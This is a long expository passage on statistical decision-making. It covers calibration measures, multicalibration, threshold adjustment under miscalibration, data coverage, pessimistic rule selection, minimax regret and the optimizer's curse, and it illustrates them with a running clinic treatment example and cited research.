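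An analyst can't estimate this loss reliably from data either. If every prediction in a sample is different, the analyst can correct each one perfectly in hindsight, so even a calibrated model appears to have caused its users a large loss. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that this problem is unavoidable for any measure that bounds the loss of people who take every prediction at face value.

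One way out is to consider fewer corrections. Rossellini and colleagues define the *cutoff calibration error* as the largest value, over all intervals of predictions, of

|average of (outcome − prediction), counting cases outside the interval as zero|.

If the mixed-up bin described above contained all the patients, the cutoff error would be 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, because one of the intervals contains only the upper half of the bin. For someone who acts when a prediction is above a threshold, adjusting the predictions without changing their order could reduce the loss by at most twice the cutoff error. The error can also be estimated from data, but the proven margin is wide, at about 0.22 with 10,000 records and 95% confidence. The true margin may be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

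Bairaktari and colleagues allow every correction but ask decision-makers to round the predictions before acting on them. Their measure computes the decision loss of the rounded predictions and chooses the rounding grid so that the rounding error roughly matches that loss. For a calibrated model, the estimation error shrinks as log T/√T for T records, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for a binned expected calibration error. If the two bounds had equal constants, the new measure's bound would be smaller only above about 20 million records. The experiments are more encouraging. The new measure had the lowest variance in most settings and, unlike the cutoff error, continued to track the loss when the best correction changed the order of the predictions.

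### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses the problem of the two groups. The analyst names a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires

P(harm | predicted probability = v, case belongs to group g) = v

for every group g in the collection and every prediction v made within it. The constant forecast of 0.2 fails this test, because harm occurs in 10% of one group and 30% of the other. If a forecast passes, the guarantees above hold within each group, so an analyst can correctly cost a rule that uses both the prediction and the group.

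The stronger guarantee requires more data. For a fixed collection of groups, the number of records needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), it grows as about 1/ε³ if the number of groups increases with the desired precision. For ε = 0.05, these expressions equal 400 and 8,000, before constants and logarithms. The lower figure is misleading because the simple method behind it splits the population into every combination of group memberships. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each needing its own records.

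Better methods avoid multiplying the data requirement by the number of groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles that part of the requirement. But the analyst still has to name the right groups. If frailty is missing from the records, no one can check calibration among frail patients.

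### Calibration for a given set of decisions

Calibration is much harder to check when there are more than two possible outcomes. A model that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions, rounded to the nearest 10%, can produce 8,008 different forecasts. Full calibration requires the conditions to occur in the predicted proportions among the cases that receive each forecast, and the data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

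Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore consider only differences that could change someone's decision. Take a set of loss functions, and for each one the decision rule that would be best if the predictions were true. A model is *decision calibrated* if, for every loss function and every one of these rules,

average loss if outcomes followed the predictions = average loss with the actual outcomes.

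A hospital whose loss function is in the set then knows its average loss in advance and could not lower it by following the rule for a different loss function in the set.

With K available actions, decision calibration holds exactly when the average forecast matches the average outcome in every region, however one divides the forecasts into K regions with straight boundaries. For a single harm event and two actions, the regions are the predictions above and below a threshold, so decision calibration is close to requiring a low cutoff error. The number of records needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

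Zhao and colleagues also give a repair procedure, which searches for the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there, and repeats. They tested it on a model that classified images of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. Before the repair, the actual loss from treatment decisions was generally much higher than the predicted loss. Afterwards the two almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly. Searching for the worst division is difficult, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation with soft boundaries. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general.

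*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to outcomes such as financial returns, where a decision-maker may give extra weight to extreme losses. Expressing such preferences can take a very large number, m, of outcome features. If people always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, even checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of √m records. A yes-or-no harm event doesn't need this extension, because each action has only two possible losses.

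The dependence on m disappears if people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss). The repair algorithm then needs about 1/ε⁴ records, compared with 1/ε⁶ for an adapted version of the earlier procedure. However, people will sometimes choose an action with a higher predicted loss. With K actions, this adds at most (log K + 1)/β to the predicted loss. Doubling β halves that limit but multiplies the number of records sufficient for the check by sixteen.

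Decision calibration still holds only on average, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use it to assure an individual patient of a low expected loss. It also covers only decision rules that depend on the forecast alone, so the constant forecast of 0.2 satisfies it.

### Miscalibrated models in medicine

Medical researchers often judge a prediction model by its *net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. For a treatment threshold t, it is

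(share treated who needed it) − t/(1 − t) × (share treated who did not).

The treatment threshold determines the weight given to unnecessary treatments. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a necessary one. Suppose a model overestimates risk and puts 400 of 1,000 patients above the 20% threshold, of whom 70 would have had a heart attack. The net benefit is 0.07 − 0.25 × 0.33 = −0.0125, so using the model is worse than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

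A prediction model is harmful if using it leads to worse decisions than the better of treating everybody and treating nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) describes a 2012 study in which Collins and Altman evaluated the Framingham score, a widely known predictor of cardiovascular disease, on a large group of patients in British general practice. The score overestimated risk in both women and men, and using it was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher. In 2015, Van Calster and Vickers showed by simulation that miscalibration can make a model harmful. Van Calster and colleagues later proved that a calibrated model is never harmful in this sense. Calibration is therefore a sensible minimum requirement, though a constant forecast can also satisfy it.

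### Repairing the predictions

The simplest ways to correct miscalibration adjust the predictions after training, using records with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts the original predictions into corrected ones. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Uniform-mass binning sorts predictions into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each prediction with the frequency of harm in its bin.

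Platt scaling fails if the true relationship does not follow the curve it fits. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which the predictions remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They also prove a bound on the cutoff error for isotonic regression that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Gopalan and colleagues prove that isotonic regression performs nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every bounded loss function at once, and they give a similar guarantee for uniform-mass binning.

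Isotonic regression is therefore the safer default, but it cannot recover information that the predictions lack. In the mixed-up bin, where the lower prediction belongs to the patients at higher risk, it would predict 0.20 for everyone, which is calibrated but no longer distinguishes the two halves. Similarly, a constant forecast would stay constant. Recalibration can also go out of date as conditions change, and even well-recalibrated predictions become too optimistic when someone picks the rule with the lowest predicted risk.

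### Adjusting the threshold instead

Sometimes a decision-maker knows roughly how large the calibration error is but can't remove it, for instance because the model is about to be used on a new population. For such cases, Rothblum and Yona propose changing the threshold to the one that minimises the largest possible regret over all models and populations consistent with the error. Regret is the net benefit lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

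Suppose prevention costs 0.04 per case, which makes 0.04 the usual threshold, and the maximum calibration error is 0.05. Among cases with a prediction of 0.03, the true risk could be between 0 and 0.08. Ordering prevention wastes at most 0.04 per case, if the true risk is 0. Withholding it loses at most 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, if the true risk is 0.08. These maximum losses are equal, so the threshold should be 0.03. At a prediction of 0.035, withholding prevention could lose 0.045 and ordering it could waste 0.04, so the decision-maker should order it.

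If the usual threshold t lies between half the maximum error α and α, the new threshold is 2t − α. If t is below α/2, the best policy is to treat everybody. Between α and 1 − α, the threshold doesn't change, and near 1 the adjustment works in the opposite direction. The method therefore matters mainly for very low or very high thresholds, which are common enough in medicine. Rothblum and Yona cite a colorectal cancer example in which detecting a case is worth 89 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/90, or 1.1%.

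The adjustment depends heavily on which error the decision-maker can bound. If only the *expected* calibration error is known to be at most 0.05, a few cases may still have large errors. For a threshold of 0.04, the formula based on this bound leads to prevention for almost everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tried the method on data from trials involving 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury. Their model predicted death within six months and was well calibrated overall, but much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. For this subgroup, using the model with some of the usual thresholds was worse than not using it. Adjusted thresholds that allowed for an expected error of 0.2 effectively eliminated the harm. But when the researchers trained models on more data, allowing for a large error did more harm than good. The method needs a reasonable guess at the error,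 and overall calibration can be a poor guide to the error in a subgroup.

### What a test on logged data can miss

The guarantees above apply to outcomes that the decision does not change, such as the harm that would occur without prevention. In the clinic, treatment changes the probability of harm, and the clinic can use the records to test only the prediction for the action each patient received.

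Treated patients in group B make up only 1% of the records, so the clinic's error about them adds just 0.002 to the expected calibration error. Few analysts would find that alarming, although the same error adds 0.04 under "B only". A strict limit on the cutoff error would not help much, because a limit of δ permits an error of up to δ/s in an interval of predictions that contains a share s of the cases. If the interval contains 1% of the cases, a limit of 0.01 permits an error of any size.

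The clinic could not detect even the error of 0.002 from its own records, because it set its predictions equal to the frequencies in those records, which makes the measured error exactly zero. Another 1,000 patients under the historical rule would include about ten treated patients in group B. A test at the 5% significance level would reject the prediction of 0.10 only if at least four of those ten were harmed. If the true probability is 0.30, that happens only 35% of the time. With 33 such patients, the chance of detection rises to 91%, but the clinic would need about 3,300 records under the historical rule to get that many.

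The clinic should at least check each combination of group and action separately. It can also weight each new record as in the weighting estimate for "B only", so that the test reflects the mix of patients and treatments under that rule. The error for treated patients in group B then counts for 0.04 instead of 0.002. But with only ten of these patients, the measured value would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, nearly as large as the error.

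## Checking which rules the data can judge, and choosing cautiously

Ten treated patients in group B are too few to check the prediction for that group, and the clinic could have known this before looking at any outcomes. Data coverage depends only on who received which treatment, so an analyst can measure it for every candidate rule at the start.

### Measuring data coverage

The simplest measure is the number of records for each combination of group and action that a rule would use. For "B only", the smallest count is ten, for treated patients in group B. Counting becomes impractical when patients differ in many ways, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics define over a million kinds of patient. An analyst can then look at the weights from the weighting estimate instead. Each weight is one divided by the probability that the historical rule took the action. The largest weight for "B only" is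 20.

A few large weights may not matter among many small ones. The *effective sample size*, a measure from survey statistics, takes all the weights w into account:

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of matching records if all the weights are the same, and it falls as the weights become more unequal. For "B only", there are 400 weights of 2 and ten of 20. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 5,600, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,600, or about 179. The 410 records that match the rule give roughly as much information as 179 equally weighted ones.

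| Rule | Smallest count | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 190 | 2 | 552 |
| Treat B only | 10 | 20 | 179 |
| Treat A only | 190 | 2 | 552 |
| Treat all | 10 | 20 | 179 |

An effective sample size of 179 makes the weighting estimate for "B only" look more precise than it is. With 179 ordinary records and a true risk of 10%, an estimate would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The weighting estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, because the patients with the largest weights are also the most likely to come to harm, and the effective sample size does not depend on outcomes. The effective sample size is therefore worth calculating for each group separately, and for treated patients in group B it is ten.

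For sequences of decisions, multiplying the weights can make coverage look far worse than it is. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a process that always returns to the same situation, where the historical rule chooses between two actions at random. Very few long records would match a rule that always takes the first action. But half of all recorded steps contain that action, which is plenty to learn its effect. The *concentrability coefficient* therefore compares single steps instead of whole sequences:

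C(rule) = the largest value, over all situations and actions, of (frequency under the rule) / (frequency in the logged data).

In this example, C is 2. For "B only", it is 0.20/0.01 = 20, which equals the largest weight because each patient has only one decision. The coefficient is only appropriate if the current situation includes everything that affects what happens next. If a drug's effect today depends on last week's doses, the situation must include those doses, which makes good coverage harder.

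An analyst usually can't calculate C for a sequence, because it depends on which situations the new rule would lead to. C can also be too strict. If past patients received either 0 or 10 mg of a drug and a rule would give everybody 5 mg, C is infinite. But if the risk of harm changes linearly with the dose, the records are enough to work out the risk at 5 mg. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients that allow for such structure and remain finite here. These coefficients are reliable only if the assumed structure is correct. If the risk jumped at 4 mg and fell again at 6 mg, the records would not show it.

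### The case for pessimistic selection

*Pessimistic selection* means choosing the rule with the lowest upper confidence bound on risk. Write R̂(rule) for the predicted risk, and suppose that it is within a margin b(rule) of the true risk for every candidate. The decision-maker chooses the rule with the lowest R̂ + b. Then

R(chosen) ≤ R̂(chosen) + b(chosen) ≤ R̂(best) + b(best) ≤ R(best) + 2b(best).

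The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within their margins, and the middle step holds because no rule has a lower R̂ + b than the chosen one. The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best rule, however uncertain the other estimates are.

Plug-in selection only ensures that R̂(chosen) ≤ R̂(best), which leads to

R(chosen) ≤ R(best) + b(best) + b(chosen).

The chosen rule could be any of the candidates, so this guarantee depends on the largest margin among them. Plug-in selection therefore needs good data coverage for every candidate, while pessimistic selection needs it only for the best one. The pessimistic argument also works with any other rule in place of the best, so if the best rule has poor coverage, the pessimistic choice will still be nearly as good as any rule with good coverage.

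In the clinic, the exact one-sided 95% upper bounds on the probability of harm in group B are 0.394 with treatment and 0.254 without it. "B only" and "treat none" both leave group A untreated, which adds the same 0.04 to the risk of each rule, so we can use the estimate for group A instead of an upper bound. The upper bound on risk is then 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.394 = 0.119 for "B only" and 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.254 = 0.091 for "treat none". Treating group A as well would add 0.024 to either figure. "Treat none" therefore has the lowest upper bound, and pessimistic selection correctly picks it.

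Offline reinforcement learning, which learns rules for sequences of decisions from logged data alone, has similar results. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name limited data coverage as one of the field's fundamental challenges. Jiang and Xie prove that, with n records and leaving out other factors, the regret of plug-in selection is at most about

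√(largest C of any candidate / n),

while a pessimistic method replaces the largest C with that of the best rule. If the best rule has a C of 2 and the worst-covered candidate a C of 200, plug-in selection needs 100 times as many records for the same guarantee. Sometimes good coverage of all candidates is impossible. If there are two actions at each of ten steps, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, there are 1,024 paths. At least one of them must make up no more than 1/1,024 of the data, whatever the historical rule was.

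Wan and colleagues cite 2021 papers by Buckman and colleagues and by Jin, Yang and Wang for the general principle. They credit a 2025 paper by Jin and colleagues with extending it to single decisions with known treatment probabilities, where only the actions chosen by the best rule need a minimum probability.

A learner can choose badly even when the data cover the best rule well. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a process that begins with a choice between two actions. If every later decision were perfect, the results of the two would differ by only a tiny amount, Δ. After the better action, a safe and well-documented option is available. After the other, the learner must choose between two options that never appear in the records, one good and one disastrous. A learner that can't tell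 the first two actions apart may therefore take the worse one and risk a large loss.

In this process, the best rule's coverage coefficient is at most 2, and the learner has a list of just four functions, one of which correctly gives the best attainable result from each situation and action. Even so, the number of records needed grows with 1/Δ² if there are enough different situations. Jiang and Xie's guarantee avoids this problem because they assume that the learner can model the results of every candidate rule, not only the best attainable results.

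### Setting the margin

The derivation assumes the margin b is known. In practice, analysts have to estimate it from the same limited data, and the estimation method they choose can change the decision.

Chernozhukov and colleagues maximise welfare, so they subtract k standard errors from each rule's estimate. When minimising harm, the equivalent is to add them. They use the correlations between the estimates to set k high enough that the bound holds, with the stated confidence, for whichever rule they select. The decision-maker can then report this bound without correcting it for the selection. If k is large enough to cover the errors of all candidates at once, their limit on regret depends on how precisely the best rule's welfare is estimated. With a smaller k, the limit also depends on the standard error of the least precise candidate.

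The clinic's choice depends on k. The ordinary standard errors are about 1.0 percentage point for "treat none" and 2.1 for "B only", so "treat none" has the smaller bound only if k is above 1.9. The usual value for a single one-sided 95% bound, 1.64, would give 9.7% for "treat none" and 9.4% for "B only", and the clinic would again wrongly choose "B only". For the bounds to hold for all four rules at once, k must be about 2.2, and the clinic then correctly chooses "treat none".

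Chernozhukov and colleagues also let the decision-maker mix options. They consider budgets for 14 American social programmes, split by the age of the beneficiaries. Plug-in selection would spend each budget entirely on the programme with the highest estimated benefit per dollar. Their method spreads the money over several programmes with more precise estimates, because an error in any one estimate affects a mixture less.

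A common objection to pessimism is that the margins are least reliable where data are thin, which is where they matter most. With one harm in ten patients, the standard error formula gives 0.095, but it would give 0.145 with the true probability of 0.30. The chance shortage of harms that made treatment look safe also made the estimate look precise. If none of the ten had come to harm, the formula would have given a standard error of zero, and the penalty for treating group B would have disappeared. The method assumes that the estimates are approximately normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for ten yes-or-no outcomes. The exact bounds used above don't have this weakness.

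Analysts who use neural networks often train several and use the disagreement between their predictions as the margin. But models built on the same assumptions can agree on a wrong answer. If the clinic had never treated anyone in group B, and every model were built on the assumption that treatment adds as much risk there as in group A, they would all predict about 0.23. Their close agreement would come from that assumption and not from any records of treating group B.

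The scale of the disagreement is another difficulty. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) subtracted a multiple of the disagreement from predicted values when training controllers for simulated robots, and concluded that no single multiple suits every task. Raising the multiple from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. This is weak evidence, because each score comes from a single training run, and the full method's scores on the hopping task differ between the paper's tables, ranging from 59.3 to 101.6.

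Some methods are cautious by design. In *Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data*, Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2020) calculate, for each patient and action, a limit that the harm has at least an 80% probability of staying below, and choose the action with the lowest limit. As the records for an action run out, its limit rises to the highest possible harm. In a simulation with 200 patients, there were no data on treating younger men for high blood pressure, so the limit for treating them rose to the maximum and the rule left them untreated. If every action has the maximum limit, this indicates that the records can't support a choice.

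This approach needs a graded measure of harm. With a yes-or-no harm event, the limit can only be 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% risk. The approach also reduces the worst harms rather than the average harm. In the same simulation, patients did slightly better on average without treatment, but their untreated results varied far more, and the method treated most of the patients for whom it had data on both options.

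Wan and colleagues fill the gaps with the worst possible outcome. If the clinic had never treated anyone in group B, "B only" would be assigned a risk of 0.04 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. Earlier methods ruled out any candidate rule with such a gap, even if it affected only a few patients. Using the worst outcome instead penalises a rule in proportion to the number of patients affected, so it favours rules close to the historical one. Using the best outcome would favour untried actions.

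An analyst can also keep every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and judge each rule by the highest risk any of them predicts. Jiang and Xie use this method for sequences because it gives the guarantee even if the analyst doesn't know C. The set of models must contain a correct one for every candidate rule, and searching it can take too much computation unless the models have a simple form, such as a linear one. The set also describes only the population the records came from, so allowing for a different population in future would require a wider set.

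None of these margins accounts for unrecorded factors. In the earlier example, where doctors mostly treated patients who were not frail, an interval based on many thousands of records would be a narrow range around 14%, although the true risk is 30%.

### Two forms of pessimism that can disagree

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of being pessimistic about a set of plausible models. One is to find each action's worst result under any of the models and choose the action for which this is least bad. The other is to find the model whose best attainable result is worst, and then do whatever is best under that model. The two can lead to different choices even with just two actions and two models. Restated as probabilities of harm, their example looks like this:

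| | Harm with action x | Harm with action y | Lowest attainable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Worst case for the action | 0.51 | 1 | |

Choosing the action with the least harmful worst case leads to x. Choosing the model with the highest minimum attainable harm selects model 2, under which y is the better action. If model 1 is true, y is certain to cause harm that x would have avoided. If model 2 is true, x is only two percentage points riskier than y. Most people who want to be cautious would choose x.

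The second form is still common in offline reinforcement learning because many methods learn only the best attainable result from each situation, which is not enough to calculate what an arbitrary rule would do under each model. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the rule, or random mixture of rules, with the smallest worst-case regret over the plausible models, after giving less weight to models whose own best rule has poor data coverage. In another of their examples, action x is perfect and action y is useless under one model, the reverse is true under the other, and a third action is almost perfect under both. Their method picks the third action, whereas the second form of pessimism picks x or y, which may turn out to be useless.

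### What caution costs

Existing practice usually has the best data coverage, because it produced the records, so cautious methods tend to favour it. In the clinic example, even if none of the ten treated patients in group B had come to harm, the 95% upper bound for treatment would have been 0.259, above the 0.254 for no treatment. A clinic choosing by these bounds would therefore have left group B untreated whatever happened to those ten patients, even if the treatment prevented all harm.

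The following table compares three methods. We again assume that only the ten treated patients vary from sample to sample. Each loss is a method's average regret over samples, in percentage points across all patients, at the true probability of harm that makes this average largest.

| Method | Treats group B if | Largest loss from treating wrongly | Largest loss from wrongly not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
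| Plug-in selection | at most one of the ten is harmed | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 80% upper bounds | none is harmed | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 95% upper bounds | never | 0 | 4 |

The clinic should prefer plug-in selection to either kind of bound if it judges them by minimax regret, even though plug-in selection led to the wrong choice in the sample the clinic happened to get. The guarantee for pessimistic selection is weak here because, if treating group B is in fact best, the data cover the best rule poorly.

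The argument for 95% bounds therefore depends on valuing the two mistakes differently. These bounds make it unlikely that a new rule will do much worse than a well-documented existing one, which suits a hospital that considers causing harm worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who gives both the same weight has good reason to use a smaller margin. With 80% bounds, the clinic would still have chosen correctly in the actual sample, and it would have treated group B if all ten patients had done well.

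Caution also hinders learning because it keeps the learner close to the existing data. Jiang and Xie contrast this pessimism with optimism, which leads a learner to explore and which researchers recommend when the learner can try actions and observe the results. If the clinic now treats nobody, it will never collect the records that could show whether treatment helps group B.

The usual reply is to collect data separately from choosing a rule for general use. Jiang and Xie note that operators of systems that make many single decisions often choose a small share of actions at random to collect such data. The clinic could treat 50 patients in group B in a trial and adopt the treatment if no more than seven came to harm, since the upper bound on the probability of harm would then be below 0.254. If the true probability of harm with treatment were 0.05, the treatment would almost certainly pass.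 At the actual probability of 0.30, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing, but the trial would harm about five more patients than leaving all 50 untreated.

### When the data leave the answer open

If the clinic had never treated anyone in group B, their probability of harm with treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. The true risk of "B only" would then lie between 0.04 and 0.24, compared with 0.08 for "treat none". More records under the same historical rule would not narrow this range.

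Assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) considers a government that has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between countries with given characteristics. The clinic could reason similarly from group A, where treatment adds three percentage points of risk. If the effects in the two groups differ by at most five points, the effect in group B is between −2 and +8, so treatment could help or harm. If they differ by at most two points, it is between +1 and +5, and the clinic should not treat group B. Both assumptions are false, because the true effect in group B is +10 points, but the clinic would have no data to show this.

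Montiel Olea and colleagues study choices between a new policy and the status quo in which even unlimited data would not show which is better. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. This is normally a minimal standard that rules out some bad rules. They prove that in their setting, where the estimates are normally distributed with known variances, every rule for using the data is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only when the evidence points against it.

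To prove this, suppose one method is at least as good as another in every state. Some distributions of the data are compatible with both a beneficial and a harmful effect. The first method must adopt the policy at least as often as the second if the effect is beneficial, and at most as often if it is harmful. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, the two methods must adopt the policy equally often. With normally distributed estimates, this can hold for all such distributions only if the methods make the same decisions for practically all possible data, so neither can be better.

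The result also holds for many other statistical models, but not all. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, an observation is always within one unit of an unknown quantity, and so is the policy's effect. An observation above 2 then proves that the policy is beneficial, and one below −2 proves that it is harmful. Always tossing a coin is inadmissible, because it is better to follow the data in these two cases and toss a coin only in the others.

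Since admissibility can't settle the choice, the decision-maker needs another criterion. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in their setting, maximising worst-case welfare means keeping the status quo whatever the data show. Minimax regret can instead lead to a random choice. Suppose the clinic knows that 20% of untreated patients in group B come to harm, but not how often treated patients do. If it treats a share a of the group, its regret within the group is 0.8a if treatment always causes harm and 0.2(1 − a) if it never does. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.2, so the clinic would treat a randomly chosen 20% of the group.

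Treating a random fifth of group B would provide the missing records and limit the regret to 3.2 percentage points across all patients, compared with 4 points for treating nobody and 16 for treating the whole group. But minimax regret doesn't always give a unique answer. When the range of possible effects is wide enough, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many optimal methods, all of which randomise for at least some data. These methods can recommend substantially different policies for the same data. Because officials may find it hard to assign a policy by lot, Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the optimal method that randomises least often. In their example with several countries, this method randomises only when the estimated range of effects includes both benefit and harm.

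## Why the chosen rule looks safer than it is

The clinic expected harm in 6% of its patients under "B only", but harm occurred in 10%. The estimate was too low because the ten treated patients in group B happened to do unusually well. Their results were also the reason the clinic chose "B only", so the error was not simply bad luck. If more of them had come to harm, the clinic would have chosen another rule, and nobody would have relied on the estimate for this one.

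The estimate for "B only" is unbiased over all samples. But if only the ten treated patients in group B vary from sample to sample, the estimate averages 5.6% in the samples where the clinic picks this rule.

### The lowest of several estimates

Write R̂ for the predicted risk of a rule and R for its true risk, and suppose that every estimate is unbiased. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the truly best rule. Averaging over samples therefore gives

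E[lowest R̂] ≤ E[R̂(best)] = R(best) ≤ E[R(chosen)].

The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the last step holds because no rule has a lower true risk than the best one. The first inequality is strict unless the best rule has the lowest estimate in every sample. This downward bias in the lowest estimate is the selection bias of the minimum. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) proves the corresponding upward bias for the highest of several estimated benefits.

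J. Richard Harrison and James March described the effect in 1984 as "postdecision surprise". James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Many researchers call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize the most.

Its size is easiest to calculate when all the rules are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The last column assumes a true risk of 10% for every rule and a standard error of two percentage points.

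| Candidates | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate, in standard errors | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of records halves the standard error, and so halves the bias. Real candidates also tend to share records, which makes their errors similar and reduces the bias. For example, if every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large as it would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

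Rules that tailor treatment to many kinds of patient have a much larger bias, because the search selects a minimum separately for each kind. Suppose that treatment has no effect and every patient has a 10% risk of harm. A hospital has records on 1,000 patients of 50 kinds, with ten treated and ten untreated patients of each kind. If it chooses the option with fewer harms for each kind, the resulting rule has an average predicted risk of 5.0%, but its true risk is 10%, like that of every other rule.

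### False promises and wrong choices

The gap between what a decision-maker expects and what happens has two parts:

R(chosen) − R̂(chosen) = [R(chosen) − R(best)] + [R(best) − R̂(chosen)].

The left side is the false promise. The first bracket is regret, and the second is how far the lowest estimate is below the best attainable risk. For the clinic, the false promise of four percentage points is the sum of two points of regret and the two-point gap between its 6% estimate and the 8% risk for "treat none".

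Berman and colleagues use the equivalent identity for benefits to show that overestimating the chosen rule's benefit is a different problem from choosing the worse rule. The table below gives averages for two rules whose estimates have independent normal errors, with all figures in standard errors of a single estimate.

| True difference between the rules | False promise | Regret | Shortfall from the best attainable risk |
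|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The chosen rule's predicted risk falls furthest below its true risk when the rules are equally good and the choice doesn't matter. A hospital that must adopt one of two equally expensive rules only needs to consider regret, which is how much more harm the chosen rule causes than the best one would. If it is deciding whether the better rule justifies the cost of retraining its staff, it also needs an unbiased estimate of the benefit.

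### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing the data. If the prior belief about a rule's risk and the error in its estimate are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

where α is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. An imprecise estimate has a small α, so it moves further.

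This correction removes the bias completely if the true risks vary as the prior describes and the model of the errors is right. The corrected estimate is then the average true risk over all the situations in which the decision-maker would see these data. The data alone determine which rule has the lowest corrected estimate, so learning which rule that is gives no further information about its risk.

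Shrinkage can also change which rule is chosen when the estimates differ in precision. Suppose rule X has an estimated risk of 6% with a standard error of three percentage points, and rule Y has 7% with a standard error of one point. With a prior mean of 10% and a prior standard deviation of two points, the corrected estimates are 8.8% for X and 7.6% for Y, so Y now has the lower estimated risk. If all the rules have the same standard error and the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change their order.

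The clinic could use a prior risk of 0.2 with the weight of 20 patients, acting as if it had already treated 20 people in group B and four had come to harm. Its estimate for treated patients in that group would then be (1 + 4)/(10 + 20) = 0.167, and the predicted risk of "B only" would rise from 0.06 to 0.073. This prediction is less misleading but still below the 0.08 for "treat none", so the clinic would make the same mistake. Giving this prior more weight would not help, because any weighted average of 0.1 and 0.2 is below 0.2. A prior of 0.23, based on the three percentage points that treatment adds to the risk in group A, would change the choice only if it had the weight of more than 33 patients.

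The result therefore depends on the clinic's prior. One option, called empirical Bayes, is to estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. The clinic then moves each candidate's estimate towards the average of them all, using the spread of the estimates to decide how far. Berman and colleagues note that this works best with many candidates, because the spread is hard to estimate from only a few. The method can also make a truly outstanding candidate look too ordinary.

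### Errors that a second sample repeats

So far the estimates have been unbiased, and the chosen rule has looked safer than it is because of chance. A decision-maker can correct for this by choosing the rule with one half of the records and estimating its risk with the other half, since the chance errors that favoured the rule won't carry over. But a learned model can also have systematic errors, which will appear again in the second half. A search for the lowest predicted risk tends to select the cases and actions for which the model underestimates the risk.

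Bastani and colleagues construct an example with a single treatment, such as a dose between 0 and 1, and a benefit to be maximised. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at dose 0 to a peak, then falls linearly to 0 at dose 1. Suppose the peak is 1, at dose 0.9, and the records contain unlimited data with doses assigned uniformly at random. If an analyst fits a straight line through the origin, the best-fitting slope is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

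The fitted line keeps rising with dose, so the analyst chooses dose 1 and expects a benefit of 0.95, but the actual benefit is 0. The mean squared error over the records is only 0.0325 because the line is badly wrong only at the highest doses. Splitting the data does not help, because both halves produce the same line.

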